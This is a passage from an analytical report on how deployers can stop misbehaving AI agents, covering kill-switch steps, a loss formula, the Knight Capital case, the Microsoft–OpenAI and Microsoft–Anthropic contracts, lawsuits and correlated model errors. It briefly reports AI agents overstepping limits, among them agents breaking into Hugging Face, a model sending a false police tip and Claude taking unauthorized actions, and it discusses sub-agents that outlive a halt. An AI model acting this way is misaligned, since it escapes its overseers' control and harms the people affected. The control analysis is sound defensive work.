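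Nadella writes of pausing or shutting down "a model", but a deployer usually stops the harness instead. A closed model runs on computers that the model maker or a host controls, and it will continue serving other customers. This matters little to the deployer, because the model only produces requests, which have no effect once the harness stops carrying them out. However, as Rescorla points out, some tools run on the provider's systems rather than the user's, so a deployer that halts its own harness may leave a job running there.

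Before anyone can stop an agent, someone has to notice that something is wrong, and even OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice. The first sign might be an unusual number of refunds, a run of requests that the container has blocked, or an angry customer. An alarm on refunds needs a figure for a normal day, which only the retailer has.

An authorised person then has to decide whether to stop the agent. The decision may be delayed because that person is asleep, doesn't know whether the evidence is sufficient, or hesitates to shut down a service that earns money. People can also decide wrongly on partial information, as OpenAI's leaders did when they restarted their tests in July. Companies can speed up the decision by agreeing beforehand which signs justify a stop, and by promising not to punish an employee who stops an agent over something that turns out to be harmless.

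The company next withdraws the agent's credentials. Doing this before halting any program is sensible because many copies of the agent may share one credential, and withdrawing it affects them all, including copies nobody has found yet. But disabling an account may not take effect at once. Many systems issue access tokens, which are digital passes that stay valid for an hour or so, and some services accept them until they expire. The company needs to know which of its services check for cancelled tokens, and should have a way to block the agent at the payment system.

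Then the company halts the agent's software. The agent may have started other agents to handle parts of the job, and these can keep running after it stops. Whoever operates the brake therefore needs a list of everything the agent has started. Some harnesses also restart a failed agent automatically, which would undo the halt. Pausing the software is often better than shutting it down, because pausing preserves the contents of the computer's memory for investigators. The operators should also set aside any notes the agent has saved, or a new copy of the agent may read them and resume the same work.

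Actions may still be waiting in a queue after every agent has been halted. Payment systems often send transactions in batches, and an email service may hold messages for a few minutes. Those actions no longer depend on the agent, so someone has to find and cancel them separately.

The last step is to undo what can be undone. The retailer can cancel a courier, restore a deleted file from a backup and ask a bank to recall a transfer, though the bank may fail to recover the money. It can't take back customer data that the agent has already sent. Stopping the agent partway through a task can also cause new problems, for example if it has cancelled an order but not yet refunded it. Database designers have long dealt with this by grouping steps so that either all take effect or none does, and agent builders can do the same where the tools allow it.

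Since a diagram can't show whether the whole sequence works, a company can test it by running it on a harmless task, with the people who would be on duty, and timing each step.

### What sixteen minutes can cost

For harm that accumulates at a steady rate, the size of the loss depends on how quickly the deployer gets through the sequence:

loss = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

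Take an invented case. An online marketplace uses an agent to pay refunds, and after a change in its data the agent starts refunding orders that arrived in good condition. It makes 20 wrong payments a minute of $500 each, which is $10,000 a minute. The staff take ten minutes to notice, five to decide and one to stop it. After those 16 minutes the agent has paid out $160,000. (The contracts, not the formula, determine who bears that loss.)

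In this case, a faster stop button would help much less than noticing the problem sooner. Cutting the last step from a minute to a second would save less than $10,000, whereas noticing the problem in two minutes would save $80,000. If 40 payments were waiting in the queue and nobody cleared it, the marketplace would lose another $20,000 after the agent had stopped.

Now suppose the payment system lets the agent make 50 payments and then waits for an employee to review them. The agent reaches the limit after two and a half minutes, and the loss stops at $25,000 even if no one has noticed the problem. But if the agent normally makes 20 correct payments a minute, an employee would have to review a batch 24 times an hour, and would probably soon be approving them unread. A more practical limit might count only payments above a certain amount, or halt the agent when refunds run at three times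 the usual rate for that hour.

The formula does not apply to harm that happens all at once. Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the police with a single form, and an agent that publishes a customer database does nearly all the damage in the first second. A brake is almost useless against such actions, so the deployer has to make them impossible for the agent or require an employee's approval beforehand.

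In 2012, a software failure that didn't involve AI caused heavy losses at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker. In late July its staff installed new order-routing software, but a technician missed one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server started running a disused function, which kept sending orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades. Its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later put the loss at over $460 million.

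Knight had trouble with every term in the formula. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Knight had no procedure for shutting the system down, so its engineers looked for the cause while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers run the old function too. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight could not undo most of the damage either, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the roughly 150 stocks involved.

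A working limit would have prevented all of this, but a container would not have prevented any of it, because the server was supposed to send orders to the exchange.

US law already required one under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must have automatic checks that stop orders from reaching the market if they exceed preset financial limits or look like errors. The broker must keep those checks under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some tasks it may assign to another registered broker. It can buy the software from a vendor, but it cannot let the vendor or a trading client set the limits. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

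The rule is a good precedent for Nadella's position because it puts the company that runs the system in charge of the controls, whoever wrote the software. Under the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems should similarly be able to stop them. But the Knight case also shows that a rule achieves little if the company's limit exists only on paper. Brokers also have an easier task than most deployers of AI. They are licensed firms with specialist staff, and a computer can check the size of a share order far more easily than it can check whether a customer's table arrived with a split leg.

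### Where the comparison with an employee breaks down

In June 2026, before Nadella proposed treating models as insiders, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urged the US government to do so in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The official definitions of insider risk they collect do not require malice, so a model with access to classified networks can meet them. Yet most of the government's insider-risk programmes refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a model may fall outside them.

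The memo recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and having clear procedures for containing a model and revoking its authority. Pistillo and colleagues also want agencies to check a model's reliability for as long as they use it, not only when they buy it. These recommendations also apply fairly well to companies. The memo acknowledges that a model that behaves badly in adversarial tests will not necessarily do so at work, but the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the following months made that caveat less reassuring.

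They go further and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. For someone designing a brake, this is misleading.

A company can run hundreds of copies of the same model, and they may all misread a rule in the same way at the same time, whereas a colleague may well catch a single clerk's mistake. This undermines an old safeguard against insiders, the requirement that two people approve a large payment, because a second copy of the model does not provide an independent check. Removing the copy that made the mistake does not solve the problem either, so the company has to withdraw the model from that task and have another model or some employees ready to take over.

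Speed also matters. Companies built many of their controls for people, assuming that a dishonest or careless employee needs days or weeks to do serious damage. A monthly reconciliation of accounts is a reasonable check on a clerk who approves 30 refunds a day, but the marketplace's agent would approve that many in a minute and a half.

Employees also face sanctions that models don't. A bank can trust a trader with large sums partly because the trader could lose a salary, a career and, in bad cases, their freedom. A model has none of these to lose, and dismissing it only means that the company stops paying for it. Some of the government measures in the memo also depend on the insider being a person with a life outside work. Agencies vet people's backgrounds, for instance, and try to help an employee who seems to be heading towards a damaging act. With a model, companies have to rely on testing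 instead of vetting, and on limiting what it can do instead of deterring it.

In some respects a model is easier to control than a human insider. A company can record everything an agent does on its systems, while most employees would resent such monitoring and some laws would forbid it. It can give the agent access for only ten minutes at a time. It can also pause an agent on suspicion alone without harming anyone's reputation, then rerun the same task many times to see what happens, which it couldn't do with a human employee.

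The most useful human case in the memo may be that of Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco. Childs used his legitimate administrative access to the city's network to deny the city control over parts of it. His employer could easily identify him, but it had not made sure that somebody else could take back control. Companies that let agents administer accounts or networks could repeat that mistake, perhaps without noticing, if an agent manages the accounts that employees would need to stop it. The people who operate the emergency brake should have accounts that no agent can change.

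### Who holds the brake

Nadella wants "an authorized person" to be able to stop a model, but doesn't specify who should employ that person. The deployer is the natural choice, since it can stop a single task while leaving the rest running. But it can stop only what it controls. If the software firm gives the retailer no pause button, the retailer has to phone the firm, and the formula includes the time that takes.

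A model maker's brake has a much wider effect. The maker can cut off one customer or withdraw a faulty model from all of them at once, and it may notice an attack that shows up only slightly at each of fifty companies. The host can suspend an account or switch off the computers, which would stop the agent but also everything else the customer was running on them. Neither the maker nor the host, however, can tell a bad refund from a good one.

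In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off worldwide access to two flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*. Customers had no say. As Fortune observed in July, companies that run important work on AI want to be sure that no one can cut off their access overnight, and the episode made some of them consider using more than one supplier.

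A deployer therefore has to prepare both for an agent that it cannot stop and for one that somebody else stops without warning. In either case, it helps if the agent's tasks can be interrupted safely at any step and if employees or a second model can take over. It then matters less who stopped the agent or why.

Open-weight models remove the second danger and make the first one worse. A deployer that runs such a model on its own servers does not have to worry that the maker will withdraw it, which is part of the appeal. Open models accounted for 29% of the traffic through the AI gateway of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and routes customers' requests to AI models, according to a Vercel figure that Fortune cited in July. But the maker of an open-weight model has no brake. If it discovers a dangerous fault, it can only publish a warning and a corrected version, and hope that people install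 it. If the deployer rents its servers, the host could still turn them off, though it would seldom have a reason to check what they are running. If the deployer owns the servers and its own brake fails, nobody else can stop the model.

The retailer uses a closed model through a software firm, so at least three other companies (the software firm, the host and the model maker) could stop its agent, but none of them is likely to do so in time. The retailer's most dependable brake is probably in its own payment system, where it can freeze all refunds without asking any of them. Customers whose tables did arrive broken would then have to wait for their money.

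## Microsoft and OpenAI

If the software firm behind the retailer's complaints agent buys an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft is the host and OpenAI is the model maker. The contract between them affects which of the two could stop the agent. The companies have worked together since 2019, and by April 2026 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. They amended their agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026. Both amendments mainly concerned money and computing power, but they also changed who can run OpenAI's models and who can withhold one.

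### The agreement after April 2026

The October 2025 amendment allowed OpenAI to become a for-profit business. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, writes that OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. Microsoft was to keep exclusive access to OpenAI's models until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined milestone that an independent panel would have had to verify. Services that let other companies' software call OpenAI's models still had to run on Azure, with an exception for US national security.

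The amendment of 27 April 2026 loosened these ties. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same five terms in almost the same words. None of the five mentions safety testing, incident reports or the withdrawal of a faulty model. The full contract may cover all three, so the effects on safety described here are inferences from the published commercial terms.

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. This probably matters most for safety, because a company that can run a model itself can put filters in front of it, delay offering it or stop serving it. OpenAI (2023) wrote that it gave the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft. If OpenAI withdrew a model from ChatGPT because of a dangerous fault, Microsoft might therefore have to switch off its own copies. The published terms do not specify whether it must do so or how quickly.

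The licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. Under the October terms, if Microsoft had refused to host a model, most outside developers could not have used it. Now a refusal would protect only Microsoft's own customers. Foley notes that OpenAI had already made deals with Google and Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud business became the only outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of agents. If a Frontier agent bought through Amazon goes wrong, Microsoft probably has neither the logs nor the means to stop it. A recall is also harder when several hosts have to carry it out.

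OpenAI's products will still reach Azure first, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support them. If Microsoft could run a new agent model but wanted another month to test it, the exception would not apply, and Microsoft might hold up the model for everyone. Foley takes the phrase to mean "unable or unwilling", which would let OpenAI launch elsewhere while Microsoft tested. Her reading makes more commercial sense, and under it Microsoft could delay its own customers' access but not the release.

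The payments between the companies give neither any control over a model, but they affect what each gains from caution. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap. Microsoft can therefore earn money from OpenAI customers whose incidents it never sees. OpenAI no longer gets a cut when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, so it has less financial reason to help Microsoft's customers after a failure, though it would still want to protect its reputation.

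OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress, which, as Foley points out, means the AGI clause is gone. Deployers lose little, since the expert panel would have settled a commercial question, not whether a model was safe. The change may even help slightly, because the old terms gave both companies a large financial stake in how capable they judged a model to be, and safety reviews depend on honest answers to much the same question.

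### Two ways to buy the same model

The software firm could also buy the model from OpenAI directly. The retailer probably would not notice a difference in the chat window, but different companies would be monitoring the agent.

| | Through Microsoft | From OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Microsoft, on Azure | OpenAI, often on computers it rents from Microsoft or another cloud company |
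| Whose filters check the traffic | Microsoft's | OpenAI's |
| Who can cut off one customer | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Who is best placed to notice misuse | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Who can retrain the model | OpenAI | OpenAI |

In October 2023, Microsoft described its own checks in a paper for the British government's AI safety summit. After a joint review with OpenAI, Microsoft ran a second review alone, testing the model inside the product that customers would use. It also added filters to its Azure OpenAI service that run both the user's request and the model's answer through other models trained to spot harmful content. Customers buying through Microsoft therefore got an extra layer of checking. But these filters look for content such as violence or hate, so they would not catch a politely worded message that refunds the wrong person.

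The bottom two rows of the table fall to different companies when a customer buys through Microsoft. As of 2025, Microsoft's documentation for the Azure service promised customers that OpenAI could not see their prompts or the model's answers. A bank with confidential files would probably insist on that. But if the bank's agent misbehaves in a way that only retraining can fix, OpenAI will not find out unless Microsoft or the bank reports it.

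The two companies have shared such information at least once. In a GPT-4-era safety update, OpenAI mentions a joint disclosure with Microsoft about state-backed groups that had abused OpenAI's technology. That case involved outsiders misusing a model, which is easier to discuss than a customer's embarrassing failure. Nadella's incident disclosure principle would require a regular channel for both kinds of incident, and the April announcement does not describe one.

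Microsoft can still be part of the chain when a software firm buys directly from OpenAI. OpenAI rents a lot of computing power from Microsoft's Azure, so Microsoft may own the machines that run the model while having no contract with the software firm and no reason to look at the firm's traffic.

### The Deployment Safety Board

For several years Microsoft also helped decide whether OpenAI's most capable models were released. The companies set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required such reviews. The board had to review any model that crossed an agreed capability threshold before its first release or its use in another product. For each model, staff documented the risks they had found, the attacks they had tried and, in some cases, the results of outside tests.

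According to OpenAI's 2023 account, the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy a model above the threshold, so on paper Microsoft needed the board's approval as much as OpenAI did. GPT-4 was the first model above that threshold. OpenAI does not explain how the board voted or what happened if the two companies disagreed.

Two disputes have become public, both over people bypassing the joint board. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used the model. He later confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version, and that the board had approved this only afterwards. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's directors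 the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. OpenAI (2025) described its oversight of releases as the work of two internal bodies, a Safety Advisory Group of staff and a committee of directors formed in May 2024. The joint board could have continued alongside them, but the April 2026 terms do not mention it. OpenAI's new freedom to sell through other clouds also makes the board harder to justify, because Microsoft would have a say over products that Amazon and Google want to sell too. A deployer should not assume that Microsoft has approved a current OpenAI model before release.

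Even at full strength, the board would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It dealt with decisions to deploy a model and left training decisions to OpenAI, which never meant to release the research model mainly involved.

### The Adams lawsuit

A court may have to decide what role Microsoft played in approving one OpenAI model. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT, which according to the lawsuit confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. On 11 December First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors in San Francisco. *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, published by Courthouse News, reports that the bank wants a jury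 trial and punitive damages. The bank also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards.

The case was the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot to target Microsoft and the first to link a chatbot to a homicide, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). It concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024. The bank alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week, over its safety team's objections, to launch a day before Google. It accuses Microsoft of approving the release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated".

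Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) likewise reports the claim that Microsoft reviewed GPT-4o and signed off on it. The bank also argues that Microsoft profited from the model and is liable for harm from something "it endorsed and helped bring to market" (complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

Insurance Journal also found public support for part of this in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which thanks Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment". The credit is good evidence that Microsoft's staff worked on the model's safety, but it does not show that they could have blocked the release or that they knew OpenAI had cut the testing short.

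When the bank sued, OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation." It promised to review the filings and listed improvements to ChatGPT, but did not address the merits. Microsoft made no immediate comment. In an earlier case over a California teenager's suicide, OpenAI denied wrongdoing and argued that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

By August 2026, eight months after the bank sued, the court was still organising the litigation. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped the lawsuit with 11 other cases about ChatGPT and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the bank opposed. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits and that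 lawyers expected 50 or more. On 4 August, Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Other plaintiffs have differed on whether to name Microsoft. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court, and the law firm Hagens Berman does not list Microsoft among the defendants. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge has let that suit proceed alongside the state one. A Pennsylvania woman who sued in March 2026 accuses both Microsoft and OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market, according to *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes October complaints by eight state attorneys general against OpenAI.

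Nadella's rule fits the Adams case badly. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own consumer product, so OpenAI was model maker, builder and deployer, and no company like the retailer stood between it and Soelberg. Adams never used ChatGPT, so she could not have limited what it did. Nadella's essay does not make Microsoft responsible for a product that another company deployed. The bank argues that Microsoft helped to give the assurance.

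If the courts accept that argument, a company that reviews its partner's model takes on a legal risk that a passive investor avoids. Some companies would probably respond by reviewing less, which would be bad for everyone else. Yet a reviewer that can never be liable has little reason to refuse approval when its partner is in a hurry. A court could take a middle position by basing liability on what Microsoft knew about the testing and whether it had the power to stop the release. If the Deployment Safety Board reviewed GPT-4o, its records would then be important evidence.

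### Ten billion dollars a quarter

Microsoft also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth. In the year to 30 June 2026, it recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including revenue-share payments, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to Microsoft's annual filing, as reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In the next quarter, revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total and about two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. Bishop (2026) notes in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

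The dependence is much higher in a press estimate that measures it against AI revenue alone. Corden (2026), in *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, attributes the figure to an analysis of Microsoft's filings. A rough calculation gives a similar result, since Microsoft's AI business was bringing in more than $37 billion a year by June, and $24.1 billion is about 65% of $37 billion. But the $37 billion is an annual rate at one moment, while the $24.1 billion is a total for twelve months in which the business was growing fast. The result also depends on whether all of OpenAI's spending counts as AI revenue. The 70% is best treated as an indication of scale, whereas the dollar figures come from Microsoft's own accounts.

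These figures measure how much Microsoft would lose if OpenAI slowed down or could not pay, not how much Microsoft's customers rely on OpenAI's models. The money comes from OpenAI itself, presumably most of it as rent for computing power. The $24.1 billion does not include what a retailer pays Microsoft for a Copilot running on an OpenAI model. OpenAI also accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders early in 2026, or roughly $280 billion, which worried some investors.

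This gives Microsoft a conflict of interest as a host. If OpenAI's agents were attacking somebody from Azure's computers, Microsoft could in principle switch those computers off. But OpenAI is worth $10 billion a quarter to Microsoft, or about $110 million a day. Microsoft might lose only part of that during a shutdown, depending on the contract, but whoever had the authority to order one would know how much OpenAI was worth to the company.

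Nadella's advice to deployers creates no such conflict. A bank that keeps an OpenAI agent in a container still pays for the agent, and may well buy more if it feels safer. Microsoft can also sell it the container. Advising deployers to put off using these models until somebody understands them better would cost Microsoft money, and Nadella does not include that advice among his seven principles.

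### Distancing or ordinary security practice

Some evidence suggests that Nadella was distancing Microsoft from OpenAI. He published the essay less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and he asked companies not to let any important outcome depend on one model. By then, Microsoft had taken on Anthropic as a second supplier and was building its own models. As early as April, David Berry, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft was "reducing its exposure to OpenAI". His colleague Wes Miller thought that, by amending their agreement, both companies acknowledged that neither was clearly in the lead any more. Miller also expected the amended agreement to ease regulators' worries about customers being locked in to Microsoft.

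But those remarks are about the contract, and they came almost six months before the essay. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI has since grown quickly, which is odd for a company reducing its exposure, even if the growth comes from earlier orders. The products don't suggest a rift either. OpenAI's coding agent was one of the first two agents that companies could govern with Microsoft's new container policies.

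The essay also reads naturally as a statement of what security engineers have long advised. Microsoft applied something like the essay's central principle to OpenAI in 2023, when the two companies were much closer. It did not rely on the joint board's approval alone, but reviewed the finished product again itself and put its own filters around the model.

The documents show that the two companies have loosened their legal ties while the money between them has grown. Nadella's motives can only be inferred. He may have had both security and Microsoft's commercial interests in mind, since a company that wants to be free to change suppliers also needs controls that work with any of them. Security explains more of what he wrote, because he did not exempt Microsoft's own models, as he could have if he had mainly wanted to cast doubt on OpenAI.

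## Microsoft, Anthropic and the use of several models

Microsoft can run OpenAI's models itself. It has less control over Claude, because Anthropic still handles the data of customers who use Claude in Copilot, and Microsoft's own contract terms don't cover the most capable Claude models. A second supplier fits model diversity, the first principle in Nadella's essay, but how much it protects Microsoft depends on whether the two suppliers' models fail in different ways and at different times.

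### From an outside option to the default

Microsoft added Claude to Copilot in September 2025, first in an agent that writes research reports and in Copilot Studio, where customers build their own agents. Customers who chose Claude gave up most of Microsoft's protections. *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* quotes Microsoft's warning that their data went "outside all Microsoft‑managed environments and audit controls". Microsoft's customer agreements did not apply, and neither did its promises about where data stays, how reliably the service runs and defending customers against copyright claims. Office 365 for IT Pros, which published the article, thought it was unclear how many of Microsoft's compliance tools would work on data processed by a third party.

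Two months later, on 18 November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure and to contract for up to one gigawatt more (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft thus became Anthropic's shareholder and supplier of computing capacity as well as its customer. In Technology Record's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic reveal major AI partnerships*, Nadella presents the deal as giving customers more choice of models and adds that OpenAI "remains a critical partnership".

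In January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a firm that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft extended its standard product terms, data protection addendum and copyright commitment to Claude, and turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers. It left Claude off by default in the UK, the EU and European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries. Government customers could not use Claude in Copilot at all, because it lacked the security approval that US agencies require of cloud services.

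On 5 November, Charles Lamanna, who runs Copilot at Microsoft, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Claude would join the services whose data Microsoft promises to store and process within the EU and EFTA. He said Claude was disabled by default in those countries. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft will turn it on there on 9 December for every customer that has not explicitly disabled it. Administrators can opt out or limit access before then (Runbook Lab, *MC1546438*). A company that misses the notice will acquire a new model supplier without deciding to, and under Nadella's rule it will be responsible for what that supplier's models do in its business.

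### Where Claude runs and whose terms apply

Microsoft sorts the models in its products by who operates them, and the customer's contract changes accordingly.

| | Models Microsoft hosts | Most Claude models in Copilot | Claude models with data retention, such as Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's role | None | Subprocessor | Independent processor |
| Who handles the data | Microsoft | Anthropic, with Microsoft's oversight | Anthropic |
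| Whose terms apply | Microsoft's | Microsoft's | Anthropic's |
| Default setting | Depends on the model | On for most customers | Off everywhere |

Microsoft is less clear about whose computers run Claude, though an answer on Microsoft Learn from about May 2026 was fairly definite for developers who buy it through Foundry, Azure's catalogue of models. Anthropic ran the models on infrastructure it managed, while Microsoft handled identity, billing and the programming interface. Anthropic may well rent some of those machines from Azure, but it operates the models itself.

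This changes who could stop the furniture retailer's agent. Microsoft can switch off an OpenAI model that it runs on Azure. If the software firm bought Claude through Foundry on those terms, Microsoft could block the firm's access, but only Anthropic could shut down the model. If Anthropic withdraws a Claude model, Microsoft probably has no copy of it to keep running.

The strictest terms apply to the strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it does so for safety. Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. Microsoft writes that Anthropic is an independent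 data processor for these models and that Anthropic's commercial terms govern the customer's use.

A decent argument for retention is that stored traffic helps a model maker spot attacks spread across many customers. But a bank that wants the best model has to leave its confidential files with a second company, outside the contract it negotiated with Microsoft. Microsoft was reluctant to accept this for its own data, and in June it restricted its employees' use of Fable 5. Kanchwala reported in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* that the block covered internal use of GitHub Copilot and left other Claude models available. Microsoft was acting as a careful deployer four months before the essay, although it was worried about confidentiality, not about what the model might do.

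Microsoft still offered Fable 5 to customers whose administrators chose to enable it. According to itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, users see a message saying that the model provider retains their prompts and responses. Microsoft classed Fable 5 as a preview model in June and advised customers not to use preview models for production work because they may change or disappear without notice.

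### When a supplier holds back

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei attributed this delay mainly to securing the model's weights and improving its alignment, and denied that any incident had prompted it. He might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted by Johnson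 (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

The pause's immediate effect on Microsoft looks small. It applies to new models, so Copilot can keep using the Claude models it already has, and Microsoft can offer an OpenAI model to customers who want something newer. The withdrawal of Fable 5 under government pressure in June was more disruptive because customers lost a model they were already using.

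A second supplier helps less if both suppliers slow down at the same time. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases and pausing some training, though neither was stopping. Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features. Government action can also delay releases across the industry. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* described an executive order, signed in June, that asks AI companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. A company with two American suppliers would wait for new models from both.

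Easy switching may also discourage the caution that Nadella presumably wants from model makers. If Copilot's automatic mode picks models only by task difficulty and price, a supplier that pauses loses work to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that market pressure can also encourage safety, through a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy a safety practice once they learn that it attracts recruits, and sometimes customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a "cool dynamic" but objects that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race too. Who is right depends partly on what large buyers reward. Microsoft could reward suppliers for holding back a doubtful model, for instance by promising not to cut their share of Copilot's traffic during a safety pause.

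Amodei supports liability as well as restraint. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that responsibility should be divided according to fault. This position is compatible with Nadella's rule.

### What a second model catches

Nadella's diversity principle also forbids a model to verify its own work. Suppose the retailer has a second model read every refund request before the money goes out. Each model misses a fraction p of the fraudulent claims, and their misses have correlation r, which is 0 if one model's miss tells you nothing about the other's and 1 if they always miss the same claims. The chance that both miss a given claim is:

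P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the rate for two independent models. The second is the addition from weaknesses that they share.

If each model misses 5% of fraudulent claims, a single model lets through 500 out of 10,000. Two models with independent errors let through 25, or 0.25%. If their errors correlate at r = 0.5, about 263 get through, or 2.6%. That is more than ten times as many, though the second model still stops nearly half of what the first one missed. Even at r = 0.1, about 73 get through, almost three times the independent figure.

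Adding a second model also blocks more honest claims. If each model wrongly flags 5% of honest claims and either one can block a payment, two models with independent errors block 9.75% of honest claims. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, they block about 7.4%. A pair of very different models therefore catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers, unless an employee reviews the cases where the models disagree.

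Experiments suggest that language models share many weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on the 349-model leaderboard, where it would give about 13%.

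Buying models from two companies helped only modestly. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, other things being equal. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by about 5 points when one model in a pair was more accurate by one standard deviation, a typical difference between models. The best models, which a company would most likely buy, therefore tended to share the most mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

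A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so the two suppliers may have been selling much the same thing. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A buyer who paid for both models to get diversity would have got almost none.

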